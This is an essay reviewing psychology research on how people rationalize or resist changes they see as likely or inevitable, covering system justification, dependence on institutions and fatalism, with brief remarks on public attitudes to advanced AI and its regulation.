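Some of the best evidence that people adjust to what they cannot change comes from *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002). The researchers taught Harvard students to take and print photographs, then asked each student to keep one of two favourite prints and give up the other. Some students could swap the prints within the next few days, and others had to make a final choice. A couple of days later, the students who could not swap had grown fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the other one, than the students who still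 could (p = .03). Only one student asked to swap, and the researchers left her out of the analysis.

Students who knew that their choice was final might have chosen more carefully, so Gilbert and Ebert ran another experiment, with art posters, in which people learned only after choosing whether they could exchange the poster. Fifteen minutes later, those who could not exchange it had raised it in their rankings (p = .04), and those who could exchange it had not. The difference between the groups was of borderline significance (p = .05). Both studies were small, with 25 students in the main photograph analysis and 29 in the poster one.

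Other students did not foresee this effect and predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference to how much they liked their prints. When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to 89 people, 66 per cent said they would rather take part in the version that allowed exchanges, in which people had ended up less satisfied. The researchers suggest that people who can still change an outcome keep looking for its faults, while people who are stuck with it look for its virtues.

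Gilbert and Ebert's students chose between two things they liked, and nobody threatened to take away a freedom. So being able to reverse a decision can keep people from coming to like it even when they have nothing to resist. However, the students made the choice themselves, and a citizen may not adjust in the same way to a final decision made by her government.

### A threshold near certainty

People might also wait to rationalize an outcome until they are almost sure of it, whether or not they could influence it. Someone who talks herself into liking a probable outcome will be worse off if it doesn't happen, so she has a reason to wait. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2004), in *When to Fire*, tested this with a game in which students believed that an attractive stranger was deciding whether to pick them for a hypothetical date. Computer dating software supposedly calculated their chances.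 After that, the students could not influence the decision, and they had no freedom at stake.

In the first study, the researchers analysed 201 students, who read that their chance of being picked was either 12 or 88 per cent. Before learning the result, both groups spent similar amounts of time on the stranger's good and bad points. Among students who gave ratings before the result, those with poor odds found the stranger no less attractive, and being picked no less important, than those with good odds. After the result, students who had not been picked gave lower ratings than those who had. The students seem not to have settled on an opinion until they knew the result.

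The second study, with 53 students, added chances of 1.5 and 98.5 per cent. Students with these extreme odds did adjust in advance. Those almost sure to lose judged the stranger less favourably than those almost sure to win (p = .004), while students with odds of 12 and 88 per cent again showed no reliable difference. This seems to be good evidence for a threshold somewhere between 88 and 98.5 per cent.

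There are two problems with this conclusion. First, students' expectations varied much less than the software's estimates. On a scale from 1 to 7, students in the second study who read that their chance was 98.5 per cent rated their expectation of winning at 4.83 on average, and those at 88 per cent rated it at 3.62, barely above the 3.14 of those at 12 per cent. Students in the middle may have failed to adjust because they had similar expectations, though the first study produced a larger gap in expectations and also found no effect. Second, the measure of how favourably students judged the stranger included how well they thought their personalities matched, and a 98.5 per cent estimate from dating software is a reason to think they match well.

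A threshold near certainty would also not explain the tuition experiment, in which likelihood affected students' ratings even when it was well below 88 per cent. Perhaps people hold back only when they will learn the outcome within minutes and fear looking foolish, or the tuition result may have been partly a fluke. There is evidence against both a pure threshold and a purely gradual effect, and all of the studies are small.

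A better test would use the same restriction throughout and vary both its likelihood and whether anyone could stop it. For example, researchers could tell some drivers that a ban has a 90 per cent chance of passing a vote, and others that their city has a 90 per cent chance of getting the ban in a government lottery. If only the drivers awaiting a vote resisted, that would suggest people resist because they might still stop the ban. If both groups resisted but drivers who were told the ban was certain accepted it, certainty itself would be the better explanation. Researchers could measure baseline opposition in a group that heard nothing about a ban.

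### When an expected change takes effect

Even a certain future change is still in the future. In the three field studies of *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Kristin Laurin tested whether it matters that a change has actually begun. Two articles describe them: the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* and the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*

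In the San Francisco study, Laurin recruited residents through Facebook advertisements and asked them about the city's ban on selling plastic water bottles. People who answered just after the ban began thought it less inconvenient and less of a threat to people's rights than people who answered just before. The study was exploratory and surveyed different people before and after, so the two groups might have differed in other ways.

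Laurin asked 248 Ontario smokers twice what share of their smoking they did in places where a new law would forbid it, such as parks and restaurant patios. Smokers who took the second survey before the law began gave much the same answers as the first time, but those who took it afterwards reported having smoked less in those places than they had originally said. Laurin suggests that they changed their memories so that the law would seem to affect them less. They may also have been reluctant to admit to a habit that had just become illegal. The survey measured how much the law affected them, not how good they thought it was.

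Laurin preregistered only the Trump study, publishing her plan for its design and analysis in advance. She asked 621 Americans about Donald Trump's presidency in December 2016, about a week before his inauguration in January 2017, and again in the three days after it. Participants were nearly twice as likely to report more positive attitudes after the inauguration as in the weeks before, though this figure doesn't measure how much their attitudes improved. Attitudes also improved among people who had preferred another candidate and people who thought Trump had performed badly at the inauguration.

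Repeating the survey probably did not cause the shift, because each person answered more than once before the inauguration. New information is also a poor explanation, since attitudes improved whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of Trump. Laurin found that people's attitudes improved along with their sense that the presidency was real, and she thinks this feeling drives them to rationalize. But accepting a presidency could also make it easier for people to think of it as real.

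These studies separate a change taking effect from a change becoming likely. By December 2016, almost everyone expected Trump to take office, so his perceived chances of doing so can hardly have risen much in January. People can also expect a law with a published starting date well before it takes effect. If attitudes still shifted when these changes began, rationalization depends on more than perceived likelihood.

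Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, also found that people showed more reactance to rules that had yet to take effect than to rules already in force. They used survey data from 49,674 people on workplace smoking bans in Europe, seatbelt laws in the United States and speed limits in the Netherlands, and ran six preregistered experiments with 4,629 more people. In the experiments, half of the participants considered a rule that was about to take effect, and the other half imagined that it had been in force for a year (Technical University of Munich, *Why people reject new rules*, 2025). The rules included a vaccine mandate, a speed limit and taxes on alcohol and meat.

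Granulo and colleagues attribute this to a shift in attention. Before a rule begins, people think about what they will personally lose, and afterwards they think more about what society gains. When the researchers emphasized the benefits to society in advance, people resisted less. If this explanation is right, opposition can fade without people being motivated to see the rule favorably. People may also have reasoned that a rule that had lasted a year could not have been a disaster. The result is therefore good evidence that opposition fades, but weaker evidence that people rationalize.

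Granulo and colleagues found that people resist a planned rule more than an existing one. This is compatible with the traffic experiments, in which people accepted a law that was certain but had not begun, because Laurin and colleagues compared planned rules with no rule at all. People could begin to accept a law when they learn that it is certain and accept it more when it starts.

People can accept an outcome a little more without recovering from it. Stavrova, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, followed 623 Americans from three weeks before Trump's re-election to sixteen weeks after it. After the result, Democratic supporters reported lower well-being, optimism, personal control and trust in institutions, and these changes lasted up to four months, past the inauguration. The researchers did not track attitudes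 towards the presidency itself, so their results don't contradict Laurin's. A voter could find a president slightly less terrible than she had feared and still feel worse about her life and her country.

Laurin suggests that as a change comes to seem more real, people feel less able to alter the situation and more able to alter their response to it. She also expects people to rationalize more on some issues than on others. For instance, support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, while opinion on same-sex marriage shifted less after the Court legalized it.

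### Telling people that a change is likely or certain

If Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons are right, a government that announces a probable ban may provoke more opposition than if it had said nothing, while one that announces a final decision may provoke less. Surveys taken while a law is still under debate would then overestimate how much people will object once it takes effect, as Laurin has argued. This might encourage a politician who believes a rule is worthwhile, but it would also help one who wants to weaken opposition to a bad rule by pretending the matter is settled.

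People may also stop rationalizing something once it no longer seems inevitable. Laurin and colleagues suggest that citizens may rationalize a regime that seems permanent but turn against it when they learn that people elsewhere have overthrown a similar one. They offered this as speculation during the uprisings in the Middle East. But their theory implies that showing people a realistic way to stop something could make them like it less, even if they learn nothing new about its merits.

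Resistance can extend beyond the rule that provokes it. In surveys and experiments in Germany and the United States, *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) found that reactance to mandatory COVID-19 vaccination could reduce people's intentions to get a flu vaccine and follow other protective measures. Schumpe and Leander recommend offering people another way to get what the forbidden behaviour gave them, rather than only telling them to stop.

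The traffic experiments only partly apply to AI. Advanced AI might threaten the freedoms of people who expect to lose their work or their say over how they live, and they might respond like the drivers. For AI builders, a law restricting their research would be more like the speed limit than advanced AI is, because the law would stop them from doing something they do every day. They might oppose such a law most strongly while legislators were still debating it, and mind it less once it was certain.

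A forecaster who gives advanced AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving within some period leaves open the possibility that people could prevent it, while an executive who calls it inevitable does not. Someone who presents the forecast as a certainty could make listeners more accepting of the outcome without giving them any reason to think it better, when their opposition might still have made a difference.

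## System justification and dependence on an institution

The tuition rise, the speed limit and the phone ban were single changes that had not happened yet. People also approve of arrangements they have lived under for years, including some that treat them badly. In 1994 John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed system justification theory to explain this, including why members of disadvantaged groups often think less of their own group than of more advantaged ones.

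According to system justification theory, people want to think well of themselves and their groups, and also to see their society as fair and legitimate. These motives are compatible for a rich man in an unequal country, but they conflict for a poor man, because if society is fair then he presumably deserves to be poor. Jost (2019), in *A quarter century of system justification theory*, argues that people keep their faith in the system partly because challenging it would mean living with uncertainty and danger, and perhaps losing friends. Believing in it also makes them feel better. In one experiment he describes, people who read stories of poor people growing rich through hard work felt less distress and moral outrage, and were less keen to give time or money to the disadvantaged.

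People might also approve of their society only because they grew up hearing good things about it, so to show that they want to approve of it, researchers look for cases where people think better of a system after hearing something bad about it. In an experiment by Aaron Kay and others, people read that Canadian society was either deteriorating or working well. Those who read that it was deteriorating saw the existing share of women in politics as more desirable, which is hard to explain as a reasonable inference from the article. Jost lists 38 published experiments in which threatening or criticizing a system made people defend it in some way. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because journals rarely publish failed experiments and nobody knows how many there were.

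### Defending a system and accepting a change

Jost treats rationalizing an expected election result or tuition rise as a kind of system justification. But someone who justifies a system is judging a whole set of institutions that already exist, so perceived likelihood is not a factor, unlike when a student judges a single tuition rise that may or may not happen.

The two ideas can lead to opposite predictions. Suppose a country with private health insurance is about to adopt a public scheme. If people rationalize what they expect, they should warm to the scheme as it becomes likelier, but if they defend the existing system, they should oppose the scheme at least until it takes effect and becomes the status quo. Advanced AI would upset many existing arrangements, so a motive to defend the status quo could easily make people more hostile to it. Under system justification theory, AI builders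 have a reason to play down the risks only if the system they are defending is one that builds AI, such as their own company.

It is also unclear how system justification relates to rationalization in Cushman's sense, where people invent reasons for something they have done. Kristin Laurin and W. M. Jettinghoff addressed this in a 2020 commentary called "What kind of rationalization is system justification?" Most people did nothing to create the system they live under, but they may be explaining their own inaction. Someone who sees an injustice every day and does nothing about it can justify this by deciding that the injustice isn't so bad. If so, people who could have acted should justify the system more than people who had no way to act, since the latter have little to explain. Laurin's research group, the MAGIC Lab, uses the word more broadly in *Rationalization*, to mean changing one's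 beliefs or attitudes to make something more palatable. That covers a voter whose party has lost as well as someone who has cheated on a bet. The group also suggests that people find it harder to rationalize when they can catch themselves doing it.

### People who cannot leave

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?*, Kay and Justin Friesen name four conditions that make people more likely to justify a system: a threat to the system, dependence on it, being unable to escape it, and feeling little control over their own lives. Inescapability and dependence come closest to perceived inevitability, but neither is the same as it. For example, a woman who cannot leave her country may still be able to change its government.

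Laurin, Steven Shepherd and Kay studied inescapability in three experiments, published in 2010 as *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo*. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System Are Likely to Defend the Status Quo* describes one of them. Of 28 Canadian women, half read that moving out of Canada would become easier over the next few years, and half read that it would become harder. All then read about gender inequality in Canada, including the claim that men's starting salaries were 20 per cent higher than women's. The women who had read that leaving would become harder were less likely to blame the inequality on a systemic problem with their country.

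This result is interesting because emigration policy has nothing to do with women's salaries. People who accept a speed limit that is certain to take effect may be reasoning that it must be a good law. But when a woman learns that her country is making it harder to leave, that gives her no reason to think better of how it treats women. If anything, it gives her reason to think worse of her government. The researchers also report that a second experiment showed that the effect was motivated, and that they found something similar in a third experiment, about students and their university.

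The experiment with the women had only 14 people in each group, however. At that size, a simple comparison reaches statistical significance only if the groups differ by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect in social psychology. Every woman also read that emigration would become either harder or easier, so the difference between the groups could mean that the prospect of easier emigration made women more critical of Canada, rather than that the prospect of harder emigration made them less critical.

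The result also seems to conflict with Laurin's later work with Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons, in which people resisted restrictions that were not absolute. A rule that makes it harder to emigrate in the next few years is far from absolute, so it should have provoked reactance. Perhaps the women did resent the new rule but became more forgiving of everything else about Canada. Researchers could find out by asking people about both the restriction and something unrelated.

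People also seem to favour systems that are old. Jost describes experiments in which people supported the Indian caste system, and capitalism in the United States and Britain, more strongly when they thought of them as long-standing. This may have less to do with feeling trapped, since some people will reasonably count it in a system's favour that it has lasted for centuries without collapsing.

### Dependence and the wish not to know

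In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), Shepherd and Kay argue that people who depend on an institution often avoid watching it closely, even though its mistakes will hurt them. When an issue seems too complicated for a person to understand, she feels dependent on the government to deal with it. Doubting a government she depends on would be uncomfortable, so she comes to trust it more, and then avoids information that might shake her trust.

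In four of their five studies, participants read either a simple or a highly technical explanation of something and then answered questions. Three of these four measured trust in the government, after texts about two experimental forms of nuclear fusion, a biofuel and the economy, respectively. The table gives the average answers in those three.

| Participants and topic | What the researchers measured | After the technical text | After the simple text |
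|---|---|---|---|
| 48 students, fusion | Trust in government to manage it (1–9) | 6.31 | 5.39 |
| 46 students, biofuel | Seeing the public as dependent on government (1–9) | 5.13 | 4.28 |
| 46 students, biofuel | Trust in government to manage it (1–9) | 5.37 | 4.53 |
| 58 Canadian adults, economy | Things people could do to get through the recession (0–18) | 5.07 | 7.23 |
| 58 Canadian adults, economy | Seeing the public as dependent on government (1–9) | 4.83 | 3.64 |
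| 58 Canadian adults, economy | Trust in government to manage it (1–9) | 4.94 | 3.66 |
| 58 Canadian adults, economy | Wanting to avoid the subject (1–7) | 3.12 | 2.40 |

All of these differences are in the direction Shepherd and Kay predicted, though those in the two student studies only just reach statistical significance (p between .03 and .05). In the last row, even people who had read the technical text scored below the midpoint of the scale on average, so they still leaned towards wanting to know about the subject.

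In the biofuel study, the researchers also asked whether politicians should have the final say on energy, with scientists and engineers only advising them. Support was higher after the technical text (4.17) than after the simple one (3.37), though both averages were below the midpoint of 5, so neither group was keen on leaving the decisions to politicians. People who were simply deferring to expertise should have wanted scientists to have more say. Such deference could otherwise be a sensible reason to trust the government more with a complicated problem, since someone who discovers how little she understands about fusion may conclude that the experts in the ministry know more than she does.

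Dependence is the weakest part of the argument because Shepherd and Kay never tried to make some people feel more dependent than others. They varied only how complicated the issue seemed, then measured dependence, trust and avoidance one after another. In the study of the economy, they tested a statistical model in which helplessness led to dependence, dependence to trust, and trust to avoidance. The model fitted the answers reasonably well on some measures, but its RMSEA, another common measure of fit, was .12. Researchers usually regard anything above .10 as a poor fit, though RMSEA can exaggerate poor fit in small samples. Even a good fit would not establish the order of events. The technical text might have made people feel out of their depth, and that feeling could separately have made them trust the government more and want to read less.

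Experiments that Kay and others published in 2009 provide better evidence that dependence causes trust. According to Shepherd and Kay, the researchers made people feel more dependent on either their country or their university, and those people then showed more support for that institution's funding decisions. But the experiments did not test whether people avoided learning about a danger.

The other two studies in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* concerned threatening news. In one, 163 Americans first rated how complicated they found natural resource management. Some then read that the country had 240 years of recoverable oil left, and others that it had only 40. Among those who read the 40-year version, people who found the subject more complicated were more inclined to ignore it (β = .41). The relationship was weak and not significant among those who read the 240-year version (β = .12).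 Participants were not randomly assigned to find the subject complicated, so those who did may also have differed in other ways, such as in education or how easily they became anxious.

In the other study, 197 Americans read either a simple or a technical account of the economy in early 2011, while the country was recovering from a recession. They then rated how much they wanted to read various news articles, based on their titles. Among people who felt strongly affected by the recession, those who had read the technical account were more inclined to avoid articles with negative titles (p = .02) and vague ones (p = .02), but not positive ones. Among those who felt little affected, the technical account increased interest in the negative articles (p = .03). These opposite effects on interest in negative articles were almost the same size, so the technical account had little effect on the average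 participant's interest in them.

Shepherd and Kay think these people were protecting their trust in the government. As evidence, they cite a separate group of 62 people, who thought the articles with negative titles were the most likely to challenge the idea that the government could manage the economy. But those titles were also the gloomiest. Someone who has lost her job in a recession may not want to read a depressing article she expects not to understand, whatever she thinks of the government.

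Shepherd and Kay's results have more to do with people's readiness to act against a harm than with how serious they think it is. None of these studies shows that people thought the danger was smaller, and a person who says she would rather not know how bad the oil situation is probably suspects that it is bad. If she avoids the news, she is less likely to find out what she could do. She may also miss evidence that would have worried her more, but the researchers did not follow anyone long enough to see whether that happened.

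### Employees who see few other jobs

Feeling stuck in a job may have similar effects to feeling stuck in a country. In four experiments, Proudfoot, Kay and Mann (2015), in *Motivated employee blindness*, told some employees that the job market was weak and others that it was relatively good, then asked them about problems at their own workplace. Each experiment used a different measure. Employees told that jobs were scarce rated their organization as less inefficient, listed fewer problems with its efficiency, played down the effects of its inefficiencies, and gave more pros relative to cons about how it was run.

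A strength of this research is that people were judging their real employers. But the researchers measured what employees reported, which may differ from what they noticed. When jobs are scarce, an employee has more to lose by criticizing her company, so she may be more careful even in an anonymous survey. She may also be making a fair comparison, since a company that still pays her on time looks better run when others are laying people off.

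Inefficiency is also a fairly harmless failing. Proudfoot and colleagues did not ask whether employees overlooked dangers to customers or the public, or whether they would report a danger they had seen. An employee might forgive a slow approvals process because she needs the job and still be alarmed by a faulty brake. The result would be relevant to employees of AI companies only if they too saw few good alternatives, and even then it would not directly show how they judge catastrophic risks.

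In *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification*, van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues (2015) found that, in a nationally representative sample of American employees, those who depended more on their job financially saw their supervisor as more legitimate. Dependence could cause employees to see their supervisor this way, but the effect could also run in the other direction, since an employee who respects her boss may stay for years, take on a mortgage and stop looking for other jobs.

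### Whether there is a separate motive to defend the system

Some psychologists think Jost and Banaji's third motive is unnecessary. Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears argued in 2018 that people's ordinary concern for themselves and their groups explains why the disadvantaged sometimes support a system. They work in the tradition of social identity theory, which holds that people get part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. Their argument has three parts, and Jost has answered each.

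First, people may just be acknowledging the facts. A team that has lost a football match admits that the other side won, and a poor person may likewise admit that rich people have more status without approving of it. Jost replies that poor people do not feel as if they had played and lost, and that a team admits defeat only if it accepts the rules and the referee. Otherwise it would say that it had been cheated. He also points to tests of automatic associations, in which 40 or 50 per cent of people in some disadvantaged groups, and sometimes more, show a preference for a more advantaged group, which goes beyond acknowledging a difference in status. But it is debatable whether such tests measure people's own feelings or just their familiarity with how society sees them.

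Second, people may be loyal to a larger group that includes both the advantaged and the disadvantaged. A poor American who defends American capitalism may be defending America. Jost objects that this does not explain why poor people would identify with a group in which they do so badly. He also notes that disadvantaged people who see the system as legitimate often have lower self-esteem and more anxiety and depression, so it is odd to say they are serving their own interests. Yet people can be loyal to a group even when it hurts them somewhat, as many sports fans are.

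Third, people may support a system because they hope their group will rise within it. Jost responds with a survey of low-income Americans, of whom only 24 per cent agreed that they might become rich one day, while 47 per cent disagreed and the rest were unsure. Those who agreed did not see the system as any fairer than the others did. This is evidence against the idea that the poor defend capitalism because they expect to become rich. It is weaker evidence against Owuamalam and his colleagues, whose argument is about hope for the group. A worker may not expect to become rich but still think that people like her will be better off in twenty years.

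Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023), who are critics of system justification theory, claim in *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)* that people's need to see society accurately and their need for a group they can be proud of fully explain why the disadvantaged justify the system. If they are right, their theory is simpler than system justification theory. Jost and others wrote a rejoinder. Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues replied in *Social identity explanations of system justification* that their model also takes account of a society's particular history, politics and ideology.

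The experiments on inescapability do not settle this dispute, because both theories can explain them. If a woman cannot leave Canada, being Canadian becomes more important to her, and she may defend Canada as her group. An employee who can't find another job may feel the same about her company. To test this, researchers could tell people they cannot leave their country or company, then ask how strongly they identify with it. If only those who had come to identify with it more strongly played down its faults, the critics' explanation would be more plausible. Hope of advancement is harder to reconcile with these results, because a closed border gives women no reason to expect higher salaries.

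### Do disadvantaged people defend the system more?

Laurin told the Association for Psychological Science that the poor, who often cannot afford to leave a country, might be the people most motivated to defend it. In 2003 Jost and others had made a similar proposal based on cognitive dissonance, that those who suffer most under a system should have the greatest need to believe their suffering is justified. The researchers found some evidence in American surveys that people with low incomes were more likely than others to trust the government and to see economic inequality as legitimate and necessary.

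Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, tested this claim with much more data, from surveys taken over many years in the United States and around the world. According to the excerpt in FORRT's *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, the average effect was usually close to zero or in the opposite direction from the one claimed. Brandt also checked whether the effect appeared under particular levels of inequality or civil liberties, as one might expect if dissonance caused it, and found little or no support for that.

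Later studies mostly support his view. *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* uses data from 12,788 people in 30 countries. People who thought they had higher status considered the social system more legitimate, although this varied between people and places. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) reports American studies in which low-status people were more dissatisfied with the system than high-status people, and more likely to notice where it fell short of its own goals.

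Jost replies that he never claimed that the disadvantaged usually support the system more than the advantaged do. Their motive to defend it has to compete with their own interests and those of their group. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that everyone has the same motive s to defend the system, and that self-interest i strengthens the support of people who do well under it and weakens the support of people who do badly:

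support among the advantaged = s + i

support among the disadvantaged = s − i

The difference between the two groups is 2i, whatever the value of s. Brandt's results therefore count against the claim that suffering strengthens the motive enough to outweigh self-interest, but they cannot show whether the motive exists. Jost is also right that a difference near zero is hard to explain with theories based on group interest, because it implies that i is small.

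But if the theory is compatible with disadvantaged people supporting the system more, less or about as much as everyone else, then surveys of this kind can't provide evidence for it either. Jost finds it remarkable that working-class people accept the status quo as much as they do. To judge that, we would need to know how much they would accept it without any motive to defend it, and nobody can measure that. Evidence for the motive therefore has to come from experiments in which something like a closed border or a sense of dependence changes people's attitudes.

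### Failed replications

Some experiments on system justification have not replicated. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tested 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently and one showed weak support. The two that failed were the claims that reminders of money make people justify the system more and that glimpsing their flag makes Americans more conservative. In the original flag experiment, people guessed the time of day in four photographs, two of which contained a flag.

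These failures suggest that faint reminders do little to change how people see their society. They are only indirect evidence about inescapability and dependence, since a picture of a banknote doesn't make it harder to leave a country or a job. But they show that a published effect on system justification can disappear when researchers test it on thousands of people, and most studies of inescapability and dependence had far fewer participants.

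In 2008 Kay and others published evidence that people who feel they have little control over their own lives give more support to outside powers such as God and the government. FORRT's *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* page lists one attempt to replicate that article, which failed. Low personal control is one of Kay and Friesen's four conditions, and Shepherd and Kay rely on the same idea when they argue that people who feel helpless turn to the government. Shepherd and Kay also cite research on couples to show that people who feel dependent on a partner come to value that partner more. The page lists a failed replication of one of the articles they cite for this, by Sandra Murray and others. One failure each is not enough to reject either idea, but together they make it less certain that helplessness leads to dependence and dependence to trust.

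The same page lists no attempt to replicate Shepherd and Kay's studies or the 2009 experiments in which Kay and others manipulated dependence. Three of Shepherd and Kay's studies had about 23 to 29 people in each group, well short of the 86 that Sleegers and colleagues recommend for a simple comparison.

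## Fatalism: giving up on an outcome still judged bad

Shepherd and Kay's participants trusted the government more with problems they found complicated. But someone facing a daunting problem may also decide that nothing they do will make a difference. For example, a man whose house floods every spring might stop laying sandbags because the water always gets in. He still thinks the floods are bad, and he may be right about how much damage the next one will do.

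His attitude is fatalism, the belief that nothing one does will affect an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, the word commonly refers to resignation about a future event that people think inevitable, but philosophers usually mean the view that nobody ever has the power to act differently from how they do. *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Hayes and Clerk, 2021) uses a milder definition, the belief that one's actions have little or no significant impact on important outcomes.

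A fatalist comes to believe that she has little power over an outcome but, unlike someone who rationalizes it, still thinks it is bad. She can therefore still be very worried. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* sorted people aged 50 and over in England into five groups by their views on climate risk. It classed 11.1 per cent as aware of the risk but fatalistic, and 5.8 per cent as dismissive of it.

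People can be fatalistic about an outcome without thinking it is inevitable. An engineer may think a dangerous project might well fail, but still believe that refusing to work on it is useless because someone else would take her place.

### The idle argument

Philosophers in antiquity knew an argument that seems to make fatalists of us all. Cicero (44 BC), in *de Fato*, calls it the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing all her life. Set out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

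1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. Therefore, it is useless to call a doctor.

Cicero points out that the idle argument works just as well without fate, as long as one of the statements "you will recover" and "you will not recover" is already true. Soto's *The idle argument and Chrysippus' rebuttal* describes the argument as an objection to the Stoics, who held that fate governs everything. The objection is that people would have no motive to act if the Stoics were right.

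The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that the first premise is false because some outcomes are fated only together with the actions that bring them about. He called such outcomes "confatal". If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, he is also fated to sleep with his wife, so it doesn't follow that he will father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with her. In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover because she is fated to call a doctor.

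Chrysippus accepted that some outcomes are fixed whatever anyone does. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a certain day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* calls this example inapt, since the time of his death depends on what he does. A better example is that Socrates will die some day.

Scholars still dispute whether this reply rescues the Stoics. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) argues that one ancient version of the argument does succeed against them. But the version about the doctor is flawed even if one rejects Stoicism. Suppose a patient has an 80 per cent chance of recovering if she calls a doctor and a 30 per cent chance if she doesn't. She will either recover or not. The mistake is to take each possibility as settled and then ask what the doctor would add, when calling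 the doctor helps determine whether she recovers.

People can make the same mistake with forecasts. If a forecaster gives a river a 90 per cent chance of flooding a town, he may have assumed that the residents will do little to prevent it, as usual. To decide whether to build a barrier, they also need to know how likely a flood would be if they built one. If the barrier would reduce the chance to 40 per cent, they have good reason to build it, but if it would only reduce it to 89 per cent, they may reasonably spend the money on boats instead.

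### When a higher risk gives less reason for caution

The idle argument is a fallacy, but people can also give up as a result of a sensible calculation. Suppose that each exposure to a disease carries a risk p of infection, independently of the others. The chance of escaping infection once is 1 − p, and the chance of escaping n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The total risk is therefore

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

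The table gives the benefit of cutting the number of exposures from 10 to 5.

| Risk per exposure | Total risk, 10 exposures | Total risk, 5 exposures | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18.3% | 9.6% | 8.7 |
| 13% | 75.2% | 50.2% | 25.0 |
| 30% | 97.2% | 83.2% | 14.0 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 96.9% | 3.0 |

As the risk per exposure rises, the benefit of caution grows until the risk reaches about 13 per cent. It then falls, because someone who takes a large risk five times will probably be infected anyway. A person who thinks the risk is 50 per cent gains only about a third as much from halving her exposures as a person who thinks it is 2 per cent. If caution is equally hard for both, the first person may sensibly decide that it isn't worth it, even though she thinks the disease is just as terrible as the second person does and much easier to catch.

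*Scared Straight or Scared to Death?* (Kerwin, 2022) presents a model of this kind for HIV. In the model, people count the exposures they have had since their last negative test, as well as future ones they can't avoid, for example because a condom might break. If they think each exposure is very risky, they may conclude they already have the virus or are bound to get it, so taking another risk seems to do them no further harm. Above a certain point, raising people's estimate of the risk therefore makes them less careful. That point is a risk of 63 per cent per exposure with one unavoidable exposure, and 22 per cent with four.

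Kerwin notes that the mechanism requires a condition that people see as incurable and all-or-nothing, and that they can't detect immediately. A person can become HIV-positive only once. Flood damage and climate change are matters of degree, since two metres of water in a house do more damage than one, and more warming does more harm. Someone who thinks that some of the harm is now unavoidable still has a reason to prevent the rest.

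This kind of fatalist reasons correctly but may greatly overestimate the risk. If she does, telling her that the danger is smaller could make her more careful.

### Correcting beliefs about HIV in Malawi

Kerwin tested this prediction in the Zomba district of southern Malawi in 2012. He randomly chose 70 villages and assigned half of them to receive information about HIV. His interviewers surveyed 1,503 adults aged 18 to 49, and surveyed 1,292 of them again one to four months later. At the end of the first survey, people in the treatment villages learned that someone who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10 per cent chance of catching HIV in a year. This is roughly 1 in 1,000 per act, and the median participant had overestimated the risk per act nearly a thousandfold.

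People in the treatment villages believed much of what they heard. At the second survey, people in the control villages put the risk of infection from a single act of unprotected sex with an infected partner at 74 per cent on average. The average estimate in the treatment villages was almost 40 percentage points lower.

On average, the information increased sexual activity by about 11 per cent. Kerwin also divided participants into ten groups by how risky they had originally thought a single unprotected act with an attractive local person was. In the group with the highest estimates, the information reduced sexual activity over the previous week by about 49 per cent (p = .001), while across the other nine groups activity rose by 15 per cent on average. If people simply took more risks when they thought the risks were smaller, everyone who lowered their estimate should have had more sex, including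 those in the highest group.

Two further results fit the model. Among people with the highest estimates, the decline was larger for those who had been more sexually active and so had more reason to think they were already infected (p = .045 for the difference). People with the highest estimates also became about 25 percentage points more likely to report having had an HIV test since the first survey, which fits because a person learns more from a test if she has begun to doubt that she has the virus than if she is sure of it.

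The evidence is weaker than the main result's p value suggests. Only 112 people were in the group with the highest estimates, and they were older than the others and had been sexually active for longer. Something besides their beliefs might therefore explain why they responded differently, though the result held when Kerwin controlled for such differences. All the measures of sexual activity relied on what people told interviewers. Kerwin (2020) registered the trial publicly eight years after the fieldwork, too late to commit him to an analysis plan, although he used the same main measures as in a paper he had written before the experiment.

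The behaviour also doesn't closely match the formula. People seem to have become fatalistic only when they put the risk above 80 per cent, far higher than the formula implies for anyone with several exposures. Kerwin suggests that they may think in terms of a cutoff, below which exposure is safe and above which it is certain to cause infection. If so, moderately exaggerated fears would do little harm, and only extreme ones would lead people to give up.

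This is still good evidence that some people behave more safely when they learn that a danger is smaller than they thought. It is less direct evidence about the effect of frightening people, because Kerwin only lowered their estimates of the danger. In his model the effect is the same in both directions, but people may accept reassurance more readily than they forget a warning.

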